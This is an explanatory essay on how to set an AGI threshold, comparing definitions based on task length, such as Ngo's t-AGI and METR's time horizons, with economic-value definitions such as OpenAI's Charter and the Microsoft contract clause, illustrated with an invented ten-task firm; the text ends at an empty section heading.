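# Defining AGI by task length or economic value

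## What an AGI threshold has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a wide range of the intellectual work people do, unlike a chess program or a translation system, which does one job. Researchers and companies agree on little beyond that. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field focused too much on single tasks such as games, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Its meaning has since drifted, and Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports very different views of it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI arrived with the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text), because people could give them open-ended requests. Joscha Bach, one of the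 term's early champions, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power than today's models do.

An AGI threshold is a stated level of performance at which a system counts as AGI. Some proposals set the threshold by task length. Richard Ngo's term t-AGI, for example, means a system that beats most human experts who are given time t, on most cognitive tasks. Others set it by share of paid work, as OpenAI's Charter does in defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying either kind of threshold has to specify many more details before judging whether a system qualifies, and those details often determine the answer.

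### Why people want a line

Forecasters want a threshold so that they can tell whether AGI has arrived by a given date. Policymakers need one too, because some government strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and its definition can affect which systems a law covers and who is responsible for them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition is "simply impossible".

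The best-known practical use of an AGI threshold was in a contract. For years Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) follows the clause's wording over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A contract needed something more concrete than the Charter's definition, and in December 2024 the news site The Information reported a very different one, from documents OpenAI had given to investors: AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made, and that its revenue share with Microsoft would run until the panel did so. The April 2026 terms ended the payments' dependence on AGI. OpenAI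 now keeps paying Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the companies have given no reason for the change, so it isn't clear evidence that the threshold had proved unworkable.

People also want a threshold so that they can check claims that AGI has been reached. After OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, however, analysts at the consultancy Forrester judged Astra against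 their own definition from 13 months earlier and concluded that it passes.

These purposes call for different thresholds. Aguilera Briones observes that a measure tied to a steady trend works well for a forecaster, even if it would make a poor public standard. False alarms are tolerable for someone who wants to trigger safety measures early, but not for a panel deciding who owns what. A complaint that a threshold is useless may show only that it is useless for one of these purposes.

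### Six choices

Aguilera Briones counts at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A threshold also has to specify what quantity is measured, how much of it earns a pass, and which person or body certifies the result, making six choices in all.

The task set is the collection of tasks used to judge whether a system meets the threshold. Anyone who picks the tasks after seeing what a system does well will usually get the answer they want. Careful authors also leave the choice of tasks open. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" AGI. According to Scientific American, they did not say which tasks to use, how many a system must manage before it counts as general, or how to establish the human level. Meredith Ringel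 Morris, the lead author, called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

The human baseline covers whose performance sets the standard, how skilled those people are, how well they know the project, what they are paid and how much time they get. The baseline could be the median adult, a well-educated adult or a specialist, and a system can outperform one of these and do far worse than another.

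A threshold also has to specify whether it measures time, money or a test score. A money threshold can be surprisingly easy to meet if read literally. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about AGI, defined as an AI that could launch and run a company worth more than $1 billion. Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money* reports that Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Huang would presumably have said no if Fridman had asked about a company that lasts ten years.

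A pass mark contains two numbers that people tend to confuse. The first is the share of tasks a system must manage. For instance, according to the AGI Society, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The second is the reliability level, the success rate at which a task counts as managed. A system that drafts a sound contract six times in ten meets a reliability level of 50% but not one of 80%.

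An AGI threshold has to specify test conditions, including tools, cost and supervision, because they can change a result substantially. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra in its Standard harness (the software that feeds a model input and handles its memory), which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 62.7%. With an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests, it scored 99.9%. The same model would therefore miss a 90% threshold in the first setup and meet it in the second.

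Finally, a threshold has to specify who certifies that it has been met. Public reporting suggests that under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI alone had the right to make the initial decision on whether AGI had been reached, until the 2025 panel was introduced. A certifier may gain from the answer, and Hanna and Bender (2025) extend this worry to the definitions themselves, arguing in *The Myth of AGI* that they mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe. Such interests are a good reason to ask who wrote a threshold, but they do not show that the threshold is wrong.

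### One system, ten tasks

In an invented example, a small firm has ten tasks, and its staff do each of them once a year. The firm tries an AI system on every task many times. It also knows how often an ordinary office worker gets each task right, and how often a specialist in that task does.

| Task | Specialist's time | Pay | AI success | Office worker's success | Specialist's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
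| Sort a day's customer emails | 15 minutes | $10 | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Translate a product notice | 30 minutes | $20 | 98% | 40% | 96% |
| Find an error in a spreadsheet | 30 minutes | $30 | 95% | 80% | 94% |
| Write a product description | 1 hour | $40 | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Reconcile a month's invoices | 2 hours | $100 | 90% | 70% | 96% |
| Fix a fault in the web shop | 4 hours | $300 | 85% | 10% | 92% |
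| Draft a supply contract | 8 hours | $900 | 75% | 15% | 95% |
| Survey customers and report | 20 hours | $1,100 | 60% | 50% | 90% |
| Negotiate next year's supplies | 40 hours | $3,000 | 20% | 45% | 85% |
| Organise a warehouse move | 60 hours | $4,500 | 10% | 50% | 85% |

Suppose the system wins a task if it succeeds at least as often as the human, and the threshold for AGI is more than half. The system wins eight of ten tasks against the office worker, so it passes if the threshold applies to the share of tasks. But those eight tasks account for only $2,500 of the $10,000 the firm pays out, so the system reaches just 25% and fails if the threshold applies to the share of value.

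Against specialists, the system still wins the first four tasks but loses the other six. Its share of tasks is 40%, so it fails on that measure as well. Its share of value drops to 1%.

The firm could also require a reliability level without comparing the system to humans. At 50% the system manages eight tasks, at 80% six, and at 95% four. A threshold based on task length has the same weakness, because the result depends on the reliability level chosen. The longest task the system manages at 50% reliability takes a specialist 20 hours, and the longest at 80% takes 4 hours. If the threshold is one eight-hour working day, the system meets it at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

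Some of the choices are harder to spot. If the firm splits the warehouse move into ten smaller jobs and the system loses all ten to the office worker, the list grows to 19 entries. The system still wins eight, so its share of tasks falls from 80% to 42%, even though the system hasn't changed. Alternatively, if the staff sort emails 250 times a year instead of once, the firm's total pay rises to $12,490 and the system's share of value, against the office worker, rises from 25% to 40%.

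Some systems would get the same verdict under every comparison above. One that beat the specialists at all ten tasks would pass them all, and one that lost every task to the office worker would fail them all. The choice of comparison matters when performance is uneven, as people in the field expect it to be. Brockman, in remarks that R&D World quotes, predicted an AGI that would still be "jagged".

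### Competing definitions applied to one claim

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with definitions that people actually use. The method, called DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI), rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test for it
- whether it requires breadth across different domains
- whether it is explicit about the role of autonomy
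- how precisely it states the standard of comparison
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, what outside check exists, and who may revise the rule. There is no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements.

A common argument, paraphrased here, is that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim can hold under a definition based on task performance, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. It cannot be judged under a definition based on economic substitution without evidence that AI has replaced workers on a broad scale. DeepMind's researchers had rated the systems they examined as "Emerging", the level below "Competent". The claim fails under a psychometric definition, which borrows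 its standard from human ability testing, because the systems had severe deficits in long-term memory storage. It also fails under a definition based on efficient learning, because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

The performance and psychometric readings of AGI can both use a well-educated adult as the human baseline. The performance reading requires a system to beat this person at a selection of tasks, while the psychometric reading requires it to match the person's whole cognitive profile, which is harder. A claim of AGI based only on the selected tasks can therefore be mistaken for a claim that the system matches the whole profile.

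A defender of the claim can reasonably reply that a system that already does most of what an educated adult does for a living doesn't also need the adult's memory or a knack for odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing the easier definition, which its proponents should make openly. That seems right. People who care about a system's practical uses may well accept the argument, but people who want to know whether the system will cope with something new probably will not.

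The paper is a preprint by a single author, Aguilera Briones, who selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked the scores independently, so the low, partial and high ratings are best read as one person's judgment. The divergence between verdicts is better supported, because readers can confirm from the definitions that "many tasks" and "the whole profile" are different requirements, whoever does the scoring. The evidence about systems dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it quickly became outdated.

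### Definitions, benchmarks and forecasting questions

The 24% score, for example, comes from ARC-AGI-2, while Astra's later scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from its successor, ARC-AGI-3. The later scores do not establish that Astra meets the learning-based definition of AGI. As the AGI Society notes, ARC Prize itself cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The caution makes sense because a benchmark is different from a definition. A definition states what the term covers, while a benchmark is a set of tests with a scoring rule, and a score on it is evidence, strong or weak, that a system meets some definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark as testing exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. These abilities plausibly matter for general intelligence on many definitions, but a system could do well at all of them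 in a set of unfamiliar environments and still be unable to organise a warehouse move.

Unlike a definition or a benchmark, a forecasting question asks whether a particular event will happen, usually by a date, and comes with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. The invented firm might define AGI as a system that does most of the firm's paid work as well as specialists do, and use its ten tasks as a benchmark. A forecasting question could then read: "Before 2030, will an outside auditor report that an AI system matched specialists on tasks worth more than half the pay on this list?" This could resolve as no because nobody paid for an audit, even if the firm had a capable system. It could also resolve as yes for a system that its developers trained on exactly these ten tasks and that fails at an eleventh.

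## The case for defining AGI by how long tasks take

Nearly everything people do takes a measurable amount of time, so task length offers a way to compare AI systems with people across very different kinds of work. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, built a definition on this idea while he was working at OpenAI. He thought a single yes-or-no line would become less appropriate as AGI came closer, so he proposed a scale instead, on which a t-AGI beats most experts given time t on most cognitive tasks. Ngo gave examples for six lengths of time:

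| Time t | Some of the tasks on which a t-AGI has to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise an object in a picture, answer a trivia question, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up a fact, blur a photo |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, write a short article, diagnose a patient, run errands online |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop a new app, review a scientific paper |
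| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise a large project, write an operating system, make a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The definition uses the word "most" twice, so a system could fail at nearly half of all tasks, or do worse than nearly half of the experts, and still qualify. The meaning of time t is also unclear, since it could be how long a task takes or a limit on how long people may work. Ngo's examples group tasks by how long they take, but in a reply to a commenter he described the framework as comparing what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time.

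The invented firm's system beats the specialists at all four tasks that take an hour or less and loses at everything longer, so it is a 1-hour AGI if tasks are sorted by length. If the specialists instead get 20 hours for each of the ten tasks, they can't finish the 40-hour negotiation or the 60-hour warehouse move, and the system wins both because it occasionally succeeds. It then wins six of the ten tasks and counts as a 20-hour AGI. Sorting by length gives the more sensible answer, and the research organisation METR sorted tasks this way when it later turned the idea into a measurement.

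Ngo chose experts as the human baseline because laypeople have little experience of most tasks. Most people have never written a program, for example, so beating "most humans" at coding is neither well defined nor very relevant. He doubted that the exact level of expertise would matter much. He also left the AI's computing power out of the definition, reasoning that a system able to do a task at all will almost always be able to do it with a negligible share of the world's computers.

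The framework extends to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity cooperating for a year. A commenter pointed out that 8 billion people can't in practice collaborate on one task. That leaves no measurable human baseline at this end of the scale. Ngo also expected the first systems that match experts on tasks of a given length to be far better than any person at tasks a hundredth as long, such as one-hour tasks for a 100-hour AGI.

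### Why time might be the right measure

A scale of this kind is useful only if longer tasks are harder for AI in some general way. Ngo gave several reasons to expect this, including that staying coherent over time is very difficult. He argued that people still struggle with it even though evolution presumably put heavy pressure on them to improve.

Commenters disputed the evolutionary part of the argument. One replied that the coherence our ancestors needed, such as stable attachments and habits, differs from what an expert needs to carry out an abstract project for months. The same commenter said that people have had only about 50,000 years to adapt to abstract thinking. If so, we can infer little from human difficulty with long projects about how hard they are for machines. Another commenter thought that choosing where to live and hunt had always required planning months ahead.

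His other reasons depend less on guesses about prehistory. A large language model learns from examples, and the longer it works on something, the less its situation resembles those examples. Training it on long tasks also takes much more computing power. It takes more real time too, and because a month-long project gives a result only after a month, developers can't collect as much data.

The cost argument assumes that a system must train on long tasks to do them well. One commenter thought developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. He estimated that AGI would need around 10^29 computing operations, one ten-millionth of the 10^36 he attributed to people who expected a lot of long-task training. If he is right, time is a much weaker barrier than Ngo supposed, and a system that masters half-hour tasks might quickly move on to much longer ones.

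Ajeya Cotra had modelled the link between task length and training cost before Ngo's post, in her 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick for AI, and notes that Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith had discussed similar concepts in 2020. Carlsmith's report estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain.

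### Why METR chose one month

Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, measure a system's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When they extrapolate the trend, they use a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, as a marker.

One reason for this choice came from Ngo's scale, on which a 1-month AGI would exceed human performance at founding startups, writing large software applications and making scientific discoveries, all of which have obvious economic value. The other reason is that new employees begin to complete their onboarding and become useful to the company after roughly a month. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn about a project, its people and its history as an employee does, and then take on work that depends on this context. The figure is approximate, since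 some companies finish onboarding within weeks while others need over a year, and many new employees do useful work before it ends.

The employment argument also has a gap, because completing a long task doesn't by itself show that a system can learn on the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a horizon is closer to what a new hire or remote contractor can do than to what someone who knows the project well can do. A system could finish a self-contained piece of software that takes a contractor a month without learning how a particular company works.

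Kwa and colleagues caution that a one-month horizon on software tasks does not make a system a 1-month AGI, because they tested only software and research tasks. They think such a system might still be quite generally capable, since performance in different areas has tended to rise together. The standards for success also differ, because a horizon usually requires the system to succeed half the time, while a t-AGI has to beat most experts. If most experts would succeed eight times in ten at some month-long task, a system that succeeds five times in ten hasn't beaten them.

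The marker can still be useful for METR's purposes. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks at only 50% reliability would transform society or be capable of catastrophic harm. People who want a warning may care about that possibility before the system meets anyone's definition of AGI.

### The lidar objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments under Ngo's post that the time a task takes can hide the ability it requires. He had once worked on the early design of a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Over a month or two, he developed his own concepts for how the device worked and what its trade-offs were. After that, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the consequences and ways around the problems, even if the question had never come up.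 His answer might take a second, but it depended on months of learning things that weren't on the internet.

Ngo replied that it depends on which task the AI is given. A month of original research on lidar is a one-month task, so his framework predicts that it will require a 1-month AGI. He argued that it would be unfair to test an AI on the exact questions one expert has been studying, because they would match that expert's knowledge too closely. He thought GPT-4 would probably know plenty about lidar in general that the expert didn't.

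To avoid the charge of cherry-picking, Byrnes suggested asking the physicist Edward Witten to pose a question about string theory that no AI could answer, and then to answer it himself. In doing so, Witten would be using the important human ability to choose which areas to explore. Ngo countered that an AI could pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called the time limit cheating, since GPT-4 would fail at Witten's question even with a thousand years, but Ngo considered the limit the whole point of the framework.

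Ngo's reply defends the definition well, because the months of learning do count if the task includes them. It defends less convincingly the idea that time predicts how difficult a task will be for AI. Byrnes compared two one-month tasks. He expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, if it couldn't already, but he thought language models would need new algorithms to do a month of original lidar research. Ngo had never claimed that AI would become able to do all one-month tasks at once. He did accept that his framework makes a testable prediction, which is that AI will become able to do them closer together in time than one would otherwise expect.

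He also questioned the example of the book. He thought AI would soon be able to summarise it passably, but that it would be much longer before AI could match the summary a median expert could write in a month, because the expert would explore a rich set of connected ideas in it. In his view, both tasks require building up concepts, and summarising a book looks easy only because people accept mediocre summaries.

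Byrnes later explained more fully why he expects language models to struggle, in the discussion under his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. When a student spends weeks on the same textbooks, her brain changes, so a sentence that meant nothing to her at first gradually makes sense. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed while it reads. For each word or part of a word it produces, it has to make sense of all the text within a limited number of processing steps. Any notes it writes along the way are more text that it doesn't understand.

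A commenter replied that notes can do more than this. A model could write an explanation of one concept in terms that suit it, then read that explanation to work out the next concept. Feeding its output back in lets it take far more steps in sequence than it can when producing a single word. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought further training might improve it. They also thought automating AI research might not require much of it, because the field's main concepts already exist.

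Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so this remains an untested argument about mechanisms. He may also be right about today's designs but wrong about how long the limitation will last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating a model's weights as it learns may be closer than people assume. If such methods worked, this change in design would answer the lidar objection, and the length of tasks systems could do beforehand might have given little warning of the change.

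### Long projects and long careers

Ngo's scale stops at one year because he thinks longer projects almost always break down into parts that people can do without knowing the whole project. He gives the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. He grants that knowing the whole project often helps, but thinks it usually isn't necessary.

If a ten-year project can be split into year-long parts, perhaps a year-long project can be split into hour-long parts, and then a 1-hour AGI with a good plan could do everything. Task length matters on the rest of the scale only if something prevents projects shorter than a year from being split this way. The most likely obstacle is the need for context. Someone writing the last chapter of a report has to know what readers were promised in the earlier chapters, and a person who sees only an hour's worth of the work doesn't.

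Tests of AI agents, systems that operate software on their own, suggest that an agent can be able to do each part of a long task and still fail to complete it. *OS-Marathon* (2026) covers long, repetitive computer tasks, which should be easy to split into parts. People completed 82.62% of them. The best agent, based on GPT-5.4, completed 11.53%, and every other agent completed less than 3%. An agent had to plan the work, repeat the same steps consistently and carry out closing actions that the instructions only implied. If it failed at any of these, it failed the whole task.

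Long tasks are difficult partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a similar gap on 108 longer and more varied workflows. The best agent scored 54.8% when partial work earned credit, but fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows. Performance dropped sharply as tasks grew longer, and agents struggled most when they had to track many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changing requirements. These results support Ngo's view that coherence over time is hard. They are weaker evidence that long projects can't be split, because a company could have someone check each part before the agent started the next.

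Learning a profession may be a better example of a task that can't be split into shorter ones. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that it takes people far more than a year to become a surgeon or learn higher mathematics from scratch. An AI trained on material about every existing profession might be able to do them all but be unable to learn a new one that arose later. People would then still have a role in the economy, so the commenter would not call the system fully human-level.

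A defender of the framework could reply that Ngo's one-month tasks already include becoming proficient in a new field, and that a 1-year AGI would have to make at least as much progress in a new profession as most people make in a year. But surgeons train for longer than a year, so the objection still seems to be a good one against stopping the scale there. It doesn't count against the definition of t-AGI, since t could be ten years. In practice, though, nobody could apply a ten-year test to a new profession until some people had spent ten years in it.

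### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo listed predictions in 2023, about 2.75 years before they were due, and gave them probabilities above 50%. He said they came mostly from intuition, informed by the framework, so they test his judgment as much as the definition. Other people's predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, although people who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect fast progress.

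In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software, which fits the forecast well. But horizons on computer use in March 2025 were about 50 times shorter. Ngo's list of one-hour tasks includes online errands, so it is hard to say that a 1-hour AGI had arrived.

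His guess about the rate of progress was fairly accurate. In reply to a commenter, he estimated very roughly that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years, or double every 5.4 months. METR later found that, at least on software, horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months since 2024.

One of Ngo's specific predictions was that AI would do better than most peer reviewers, the researchers who judge papers before publication. This probably came true. Between August and November 2025, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' largest advantage was in identifying technical errors. Respondents rated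 them worse at keeping minor issues in proportion and somewhat more likely to contain errors. Everyone knew which reviews came from AI, and the survey was voluntary, so the ratings may partly reflect people's attitudes towards AI.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, got 60.0% on a combined score for correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average, so it may have gained by leaving out its weaker points. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them, partly because AI reviewers repeat one another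 much more than people do. This is compatible with Ngo's prediction, because a system can be better than most individual reviewers and still make a poor panel.

Whether this prediction counts as correct depends heavily on the resolution criteria. Jacob Pfau posted the question *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. He planned to ask Ngo in January 2026 whether AI was better than the median reviewer at ICLR, another AI conference. Ngo was to consider separately which reviews people preferred without knowing who wrote them, and which were better at spotting important errors. Neither the AAAI survey nor the study of *Nature*-family papers makes exactly this comparison.

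Ngo also predicted that AI would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes, but this prediction failed. The usual test, OSWorld, has 369 tasks, and Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* puts the median time people need for them at about 112 seconds. In October 2025, *Surfer 2* (2025) reported that its agent completed 60.1% of the tasks with one attempt at each, compared with 72.4% for people. In February 2026, *Agent Alpha* (2026) reported 77.29%, compared with about 72.6% for the best earlier system. AI had therefore roughly caught up with the average person on this test around the deadline, but the prediction required it to beat every person on every such task.

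Later results showed more clearly that a ten-minute limit was a poor guide to which tasks AI would find easy. By July 2026 the best agents exceeded 85% on a revised version of the test, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). But Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested agents across six platforms on tasks that took people a little over three minutes on average. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of them, and people completed 77.3%. The leading models beat people on Linux, but even the best results on iPhones and Macs were more than 25 percentage points below the human ones.

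Ngo correctly predicted that the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes on its mostly software tasks. In METR's earlier work, horizons at 80% reliability had been four to six times shorter, so robustly pursuing a plan over several days was well beyond what METR had measured. In mid-2026, agents still failed to complete most of the computer workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take people a median of only about 1.6 hours.

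His prediction about mathematics is much harder to judge. He expected humans to remain better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, but expected AI to have proved at least one new theorem. Unimportant new theorems are easy to produce, and he didn't say how important this one had to be or how much people could help. The Manifold question *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* has draft criteria that rule out any human guidance after training, which is stricter than anything Ngo wrote. One trader who had bet on the question called it "super ambiguous".

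The prediction that AI would write better multi-step plans than any human has a similar problem. Ngo tried to make it more precise by explaining that AI would make better plans than any individual could, averaged across all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. To check this, someone would have to get plans from both AI and people for a wide range of companies and decide which were better. Experts might favor plans that merely sound convincing. Business results would be more informative, but a company can follow only one plan at a time, and its results also depend on its staff, competitors and luck.

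## The case for defining AGI by economic value

Ngo's scale sorts tasks by length, regardless of how much anyone wants them done, so an hour of online errands counts as much as an hour spent diagnosing a patient. Definitions based on economic value focus instead on the work people pay for. The best known comes from OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, though nearly every term in that definition is open to interpretation.

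### The Charter's wording

OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has promised that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The promise depends on this definition because a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and anyone applying the promise has to know what would count as success.

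The words "highly autonomous" rule out tools that a person has to operate at every step. This matters because such tools have long outperformed people. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that Google's search engine has recalled more than any single person for at least a decade, and nobody has called it AGI. But the Charter gives no measure of autonomy, so it's unclear whether a system would count if it worked alone for a day and then needed a manager's approval, as many employees do.

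The plural "systems" could be read to mean that thousands of specialised programs, each good at one job, together count as AGI. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft seems to rule out this reading by requiring a single system. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

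To "outperform humans", a system presumably has to do better than people. Fortune (2025) paraphrases the definition as doing the work as well as a human or better, which is an easier standard to meet. The Charter also doesn't specify whether performance means quality alone or includes speed and cost. The invented firm's system drafts a sound contract 75% of the time, while a specialist does so 95% of the time for $900. If the system's drafts cost $1 each, the firm might well prefer them for routine contracts and pay a lawyer to check them, even though they are worse.

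"Most" presumably means more than half, but the Charter leaves open whether that is half of all tasks, jobs or pay. "Economically valuable work" is just as open. A definition that relies on wages counts a childminder's work but excludes the same valuable work when parents do it unpaid for their own children. Given these ambiguities, it isn't surprising that people have disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met the definition.

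OpenAI hasn't always used the Charter's wording either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. New principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### Four ways to count economic value

The Charter's idea can be measured in at least four ways: by the share of tasks a system can do, the share of occupations, the share of the wage bill, or the money it earns. Suppose the invented firm's ten tasks belong to four jobs, and the human baseline is again the ordinary office worker.

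| Job | Tasks | Pay | Tasks the system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and web shop | Spreadsheet error, invoices, web fault | $430 | 3 of 3 |
| Marketing | Translation, product description, survey | $1,160 | 3 of 3 |
| Purchasing | Supply contract, negotiation | $3,900 | 1 of 2 |
| Office management | Customer emails, warehouse move | $4,510 | 1 of 2 |

As before, the system takes over 80% of the tasks, which account for 25% of the pay. But it can do only two of the four jobs completely, so it doesn't meet a threshold of more than half of all occupations. If only complete jobs count, its share of the wage bill drops to 16%. If its developer charges the firm $5 a task, the system brings in $40 a year.

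The share of tasks AI can do is the easiest of these measures to test, but the result depends on how finely the tester divides the work. Counting occupations better reflects people's worries about losing their jobs, although a single difficult task can prevent AI from doing a whole job. The wage bill gives more weight to work that employers spend more on. Earnings are the only measure that doesn't require comparing AI with people, which makes them simple to check but, as the Microsoft contract shows, hard to interpret.

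Fletcher and Khan describe the Economic Turing Test, in which Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, combines occupations and pay. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work without revealing that it is an AI and the employer decides to hire it. Mann defines "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, as AI that passes for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. The invented firm's system would reach 16%, far below his threshold, even if the firm hired it for both of the jobs it can do.

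### Why economic value is attractive

Many people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know what will happen to their jobs, their savings or the balance of power between countries. A system that could do most paid work would directly affect all three. They would learn much less from a system's high score on puzzles, because they'd still have to guess what employers could do with it. The Charter also links AGI to its effects on society. Its first principle is that AGI should benefit everyone, and it warns against uses that concentrate power too much.

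However, some important consequences could come earlier. The Charter predicts that AI will have a broad impact on society before AGI. A system that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it did hardly any paid work. A government that waited for the economic threshold before taking precautions could easily act too late.

Another advantage of weighting tasks by pay is that the definition's author doesn't choose the weights. Wages result from decisions by many employers and workers who have no interest in how anyone defines AGI. Splitting the invented firm's warehouse move into ten smaller jobs lowered the system's share of tasks, but its share of pay would have stayed at 25%, because the ten jobs together still cost $4,500.

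But pay is a rough guide to how much work matters. Pay depends on how scarce a skill is, how much bargaining power workers have and where they live. An hour of bookkeeping in Zurich costs far more than the same hour in Dhaka, so a worldwide wage bill gives extra weight to work in rich countries. People who think nursing is worth more than its wage won't be satisfied with these weights, although they would probably find it hard to agree on better ones.

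Economic value is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer can train a system on a benchmark, and the benchmark measures only what its designers thought of. A customer who pays for a system to handle purchasing for a year also notices if it annoys suppliers or forgets last month's agreements. Mann's test uses this by leaving the judgment to an employer.

This advantage is strongest when real buyers decide. Before anyone has hired a system, people have to judge whether it could do a job from samples of work, such as those in OpenAI's GDPval test, and developers can train for those too. Earnings can also be misleading. Huang's example of a billion-dollar company that doesn't last would satisfy a definition based on earnings without showing much general ability.

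### The clause in the Microsoft contract

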